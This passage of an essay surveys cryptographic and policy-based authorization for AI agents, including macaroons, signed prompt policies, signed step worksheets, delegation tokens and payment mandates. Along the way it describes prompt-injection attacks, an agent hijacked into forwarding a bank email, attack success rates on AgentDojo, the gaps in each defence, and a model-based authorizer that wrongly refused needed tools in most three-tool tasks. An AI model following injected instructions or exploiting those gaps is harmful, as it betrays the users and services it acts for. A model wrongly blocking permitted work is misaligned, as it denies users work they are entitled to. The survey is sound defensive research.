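The agent can't remove the time limit without *s*₁, the key that produced *s*₂, and HMAC doesn't reveal its key. It can add a restriction using only *s*₂, which it has, so it can give a narrower token to a second agent that arranges meetings, without contacting the calendar service. Adding "only the private calendar" would not open that calendar, because the earlier calendar restriction would still apply and no calendar satisfies both. If Ana wants to cancel the permission early, the service can delete *k*, which disables the token and every narrower copy.

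The restrictions don't bind anyone who holds an earlier code. Ana's calendar program still has *s*₀, so an attacker who took over that program could open everything. The macaroon is also a bearer token, so it works for anyone who obtains a copy. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested an OAuth extension called DPoP, which addresses theft by tying a token to a private key that the holder must use for each request. The paper reports that all eight test cases came out as intended, including a stolen token without its key and a repeated proof. DPoP doesn't help if someone has misled the agent, because the agent has both the token and the key.

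### Prompts that can only lose rights

An agent often turns one request into several prompts for itself or for other agents. "Analyse the quarterly sales" might lead to "search the fourth-quarter report for revenue". Instructions planted in a document can end up in these later prompts. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies the macaroon's one-way rule to them, so that a derived prompt can lose rights but never gain them.

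Each prompt has a text, an identifier, a reference to the prompt it came from, a policy and a signature over all of these. The policy lists allowed resources *A*, denied resources *D* and other constraints, such as read-only access. When the agent derives a new prompt, the system combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

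*D*(child) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

For the other constraints, it keeps the strictest. Software in front of each tool checks the signature and the policy before the tool runs.

The paper proves four theorems about this system. A derived prompt never has more permissions than its parent, a resource that one prompt denies stays denied in all its descendants, and the chain of prompts cannot exceed a fixed length. So no series of tool calls can reach a resource that the first prompt denied. The proofs are short because an intersection can't be larger than the sets it comes from. The guarantees hold however badly someone misleads the model, as long as attackers can't break the cryptography, corrupt the registry of agents' keys or tamper with the model provider. They also depend on a good first policy, which Rajagopalan and Rao call their biggest limitation.

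The evaluation is much less thorough than the theory. The paper describes one representative attack in each of six categories and reports that the system detected every attack, with no false alarms and 1.8 per cent overhead. One category is rewording a request to avoid forbidden terms. The defence against it is a model's estimate of how far a prompt has drifted from the original request. The paper classes this estimate as advisory, so the theorems do not cover it. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the implementation extends.

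### Steps signed in advance

The scheme in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent less freedom. Before the agent starts, a member of staff prepares a worksheet and signs it with their own key. The worksheet is a series of templates, each of which names a tool, fixes some of its parameters and lists what the agent may put in the others. A template for paying a supplier might fix the account number and let the agent fill in the invoice number.

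The signing program works backwards from the last step, so that each block *B* contains a template *T* and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the next block:

*Bᵢ* = *Tᵢ* ‖ *H*(*Bᵢ*₊₁)

The bars join the two parts. The staff member signs only the hash of the first block and the number of blocks. This fixes every template and its position, because changing any block would change all the hashes before it. While the agent works, a controller made of ordinary software verifies the signature once, checks each block's hash and releases one template at a time. It runs a tool call only if the call fits the current template.

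An attacker who wants a different call has to forge a signature or find two blocks with the same hash, and both are infeasible. The guarantee holds only if staff keep their keys safe and nobody has compromised the controller.

The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks with planted instructions.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the system | With the system | Harmless tasks completed without the system | With the system |
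|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% | 0.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 75.0% |

The remaining 8.3 per cent came from a test that counted the attack as successful if the agent mentioned a certain hotel in its answer. The controller doesn't check what the agent writes to the user.

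In another 85 cases, which are closer to the forged bank transfer, the attacker kept the intended tool and changed only details such as the payee or the amount. GPT-4o-mini used the attacker's details every time without the system and never with it. On 30 longer office tasks without any attack, the agent passed 26.9 per cent of the checkpoints with the system and 32.8 per cent without it. The cryptography took about a millisecond, but runs under attack took about 18 times as long because the agent had to plan again after each refusal.

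Weng and colleagues exclude agents that choose their own tools and steps as they go. Somebody can write templates in advance for a quarterly report, because it follows the same steps each time, but not for a trip whose later bookings depend on what the agent finds.

### Credentials that name the agent

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, classes an agent's use of its user's browser session as impersonation. It recommends delegation instead, in which the agent presents a token that names both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it.

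*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, as an ordinary sign-in does. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third is the delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and contains the scope of the delegation, along with either an expiry time or a way to revoke it. A service that received all three could record that Ana's agent, not Ana, had approved an access request.

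Somebody still has to define the scope. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too imprecise to enforce, since two people may disagree about which emails are "private". They suggest that a model translate the user's words into formal rules for the user to review. If she gives the agent access to a project's folders but not to the financial ones, the rules would list both. They prefer to limit resources instead of tasks, because software can list folders more easily than it can list everything an agent might do with them. An agent with permission to use a folder can still misuse its files, for example by sending them to the wrong person.

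### Working out the permission from the task

Two other designs try to limit the task itself. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) place a trusted program between the user and the agent. The program records the user's prompt and passes it to the server that issues OAuth tokens. When the agent asks for permission to use a tool, a language model at that server judges whether the task needs the tool.

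The model's accuracy fell from 96 per cent with one tool per task to 72 per cent with three, where it approved only 57 per cent of the tools the task needed. Because one wrong refusal can stop a whole task, the researchers also counted the combined effect on three-tool tasks, and put the rate of wrongful refusal at 78 per cent. These tasks only hinted at the tools they needed. On a public set of tasks with more explicit wording, the model approved 86 per cent of the necessary tools.

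Sharma and colleagues' system checks the details of each action as well as the tool. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. She signs the task, and both banks receive it. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program, and ordinary software derives a rule for the payment from that program. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure. The agent passes the signed figure to Chase, which checks the signature, calculates a quarter and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

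The researchers tested the system on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for instance by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. The system sent all 634 calls to the user for approval. It let 71 of the tasks run without asking the user, and all 100 once the researchers had reworded the vague ones. The test shows that precisely worded tasks produced precise rules. A mistake in the translation would usually cause a needless question, because the bank refuses anything that no rule covers.

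The same idea can be implemented with macaroons. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that selects permissions by how well they match the task and issues them as macaroons so that agents can pass on narrower versions.

### Payment mandates

Exact tokens suit payments because a purchase has a seller, an amount and usually a list of goods. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. In the original version, a buyer who is present signs a cart mandate, which contains the goods and the total price. A buyer who will be away signs an intent mandate beforehand, with limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and the agent may buy something within those limits. A third record, the payment mandate, shows the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

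Changing the price after Ana signs a cart mandate invalidates her signature. An intent mandate protects her less, because "an office chair for under $300" also describes a bad chair from a dishonest shop, but the $300 limit still caps what she can lose. Hossen suggests that mandates could also be used to send the enforcing service a list of what a task authorises.

In a dispute, a mandate is better evidence than a log entry because it shows exactly what was signed and with which key, though not what the keyholder had read.

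### When the issuer signs a forged request

A token proves only that somebody issued certain permissions. Zhu and Wang note that a valid token does not establish that the user's current request supports a particular action. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes the general problem as "the valid request made for an invalid reason".

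Suppose the agent's website uses exact tokens when Ana clicks the "Programme" link. The site submits the stranger's prompt as hers. The issuing server determines that the task requires one search of her mailbox and one message to the stranger's address, and it signs a token for exactly that, valid for five minutes. The mail service checks the signature, recipient and time, which are all correct, and forwards the bank's email. The token stops the agent from doing anything beyond the stranger's instructions, but it doesn't protect Ana from those instructions.

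A design's exposure to forged requests depends on who signs first. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, the agent's own key signs the first prompt, so the signature shows that the agent accepted the prompt but not that Ana wrote it. If a stranger wrote that prompt, the check for drift would compare later steps with the stranger's text and pass any that matched it. The trusted program that El Helou and colleagues propose would record whatever prompt reached it, including one from a link.

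Sharma and colleagues have the user sign the task, but they assume that the interface is authentic and that the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it. Their 634 hostile calls all departed from a genuine task, so the perfect result doesn't show how their method would handle a forged task.

Weng and colleagues consider an outsider who fakes the scheduled request that begins a financial report. The fake request releases no templates, because the outsider doesn't have a staff member's key. But the signature on a worksheet covers the steps and how many there are, so someone could use an old worksheet to submit last quarter's payments again unless it contains a date or serial number and the controller checks it.

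Designers can answer the objection in several ways, each of which leaves something open.

One is a trusted input path, in which the issuer signs only text that the user has typed or confirmed in a window that no link, page or other program can write to. This would have stopped AgentForger and the version of PromptFiction that submitted its own prompt. It doesn't help if Ana pastes in a stranger's text, or confirms a long prompt without reading to the end. The window also has to display everything the issuer signs, which is the problem of consent integrity again. Requests from webhooks and timers have no window, so they need a permission that someone signed earlier.

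The issuer could also require a physical gesture on a device, as a passkey does. A passkey is a private key on a phone or computer that signs only after the owner unlocks it, usually with a fingerprint, face or PIN. A script like the one that clicked "Allow" in Claude's Dispatch feature could not unlock the key by itself. But an ordinary passkey prompt shows the website's name and not the recipient of an email, so Ana might touch the sensor because she assumes she is being asked to sign in again. The device would have to display the action and include it in what it signs, as a hardware wallet does, and Ana would still have to read it.

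Narrow scope limits the damage only if the limit comes from somewhere other than the prompt. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a rule for combining two scopes. A scope *S* consists of permitted resources *R*, permitted kinds of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D* and forbidden combinations of actions *X*:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

If *S*₁ is a limit that Ana set last month and *S*₂ comes from today's prompt, a forged prompt can only lead to actions within her limit. She could forbid any task that both reads mail and sends to an outside address, which would have kept the bank's email inside the firm. That rule would also stop her agent from forwarding invoices to an outside accountant. She could make an exception for the accountant's address, as long as no prompt can add exceptions.

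Short-lived tokens help least against a quick theft. Ana's agent forwarded the email within half a minute, and few tokens could expire sooner and still be useful. Expiry would do more against the agent that AgentForger created, which would have lost its access when its token ran out. But a genuine daily summary would lose its access too, and if Ana has to renew that permission every week, she will probably do so without much thought.

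### What exact permissions cost

People often give agents tasks that don't determine exactly what the agent may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of "triage these tickets", which states a goal and leaves the agent to work out the steps. The paper describes the link between such a request and an enforceable permission as the unsolved problem, and the token's format as a lesser one.

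Sharma and colleagues had to make 29 tasks explicit. One told the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The new version gave the colleague's name, her email address and both channels. An agent can rewrite a task this way itself by looking up the details and highlighting them for the user to confirm. As with the authority envelope, this fails if the details come from a source that a stranger has altered.

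Exact tokens can reduce or add consent steps, depending on what they replace. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, so for those tasks one signature replaced several prompts. But someone who connected her mailbox once and has never seen a prompt since would have to approve every task.

Reusable permissions reduce how often the agent has to ask the user. On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, Li and colleagues' ConLeash let 98.3 per cent of harmless calls run without asking and caught 99.4 per cent of calls that exceeded an earlier permission. But a forged request can also use Ana's reusable permission if the request stays within its limits.

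Signatures also require somebody to look after the keys. If Ana signs tasks with a key on her phone, she needs a new key when she loses the phone, and whoever can reset her key can sign in her name. A bank may already keep its keys in special hardware, but a small firm would probably leave key management to the company that supplies the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a vault that holds the credentials and gives an agent only references to them. The agent then can't leak a credential, but someone who misleads the agent could still get it to ask the vault to use one.

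The largest obstacle may be getting services to adopt such tokens. According to Li and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol defines no way to limit a user's consent to particular parameters or to revoke it. *AI Identity* reports that OAuth was designed for a person who is present to consent and for a single step from application to service, and that no standard format exists for a longer chain of agents. Services would also have to agree on when one permission is narrower than another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that the ordering of permissions differs from one field to another, so a bank can't use a mail service's rules to decide which of two payment permissions is narrower.

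In Sharma and colleagues' design, each service runs a language model on the task, at an average cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task in their tests. Each service also sees the whole instruction, so if Ana asked her agent to pay a supplier and then email her doctor, her bank would see both requests.

A service can avoid the changes if an organisation runs a trusted proxy that holds ordinary OAuth tokens and checks each call against the task. This is easier to introduce, but anyone who breaks into the proxy gets the broad tokens. A simpler option for Ana's firm today is to let the mail connector read but not send, though Ana would then have to send her own replies. An agent following the forged request could still have found the bank's email, but it could not have forwarded it through her mailbox.
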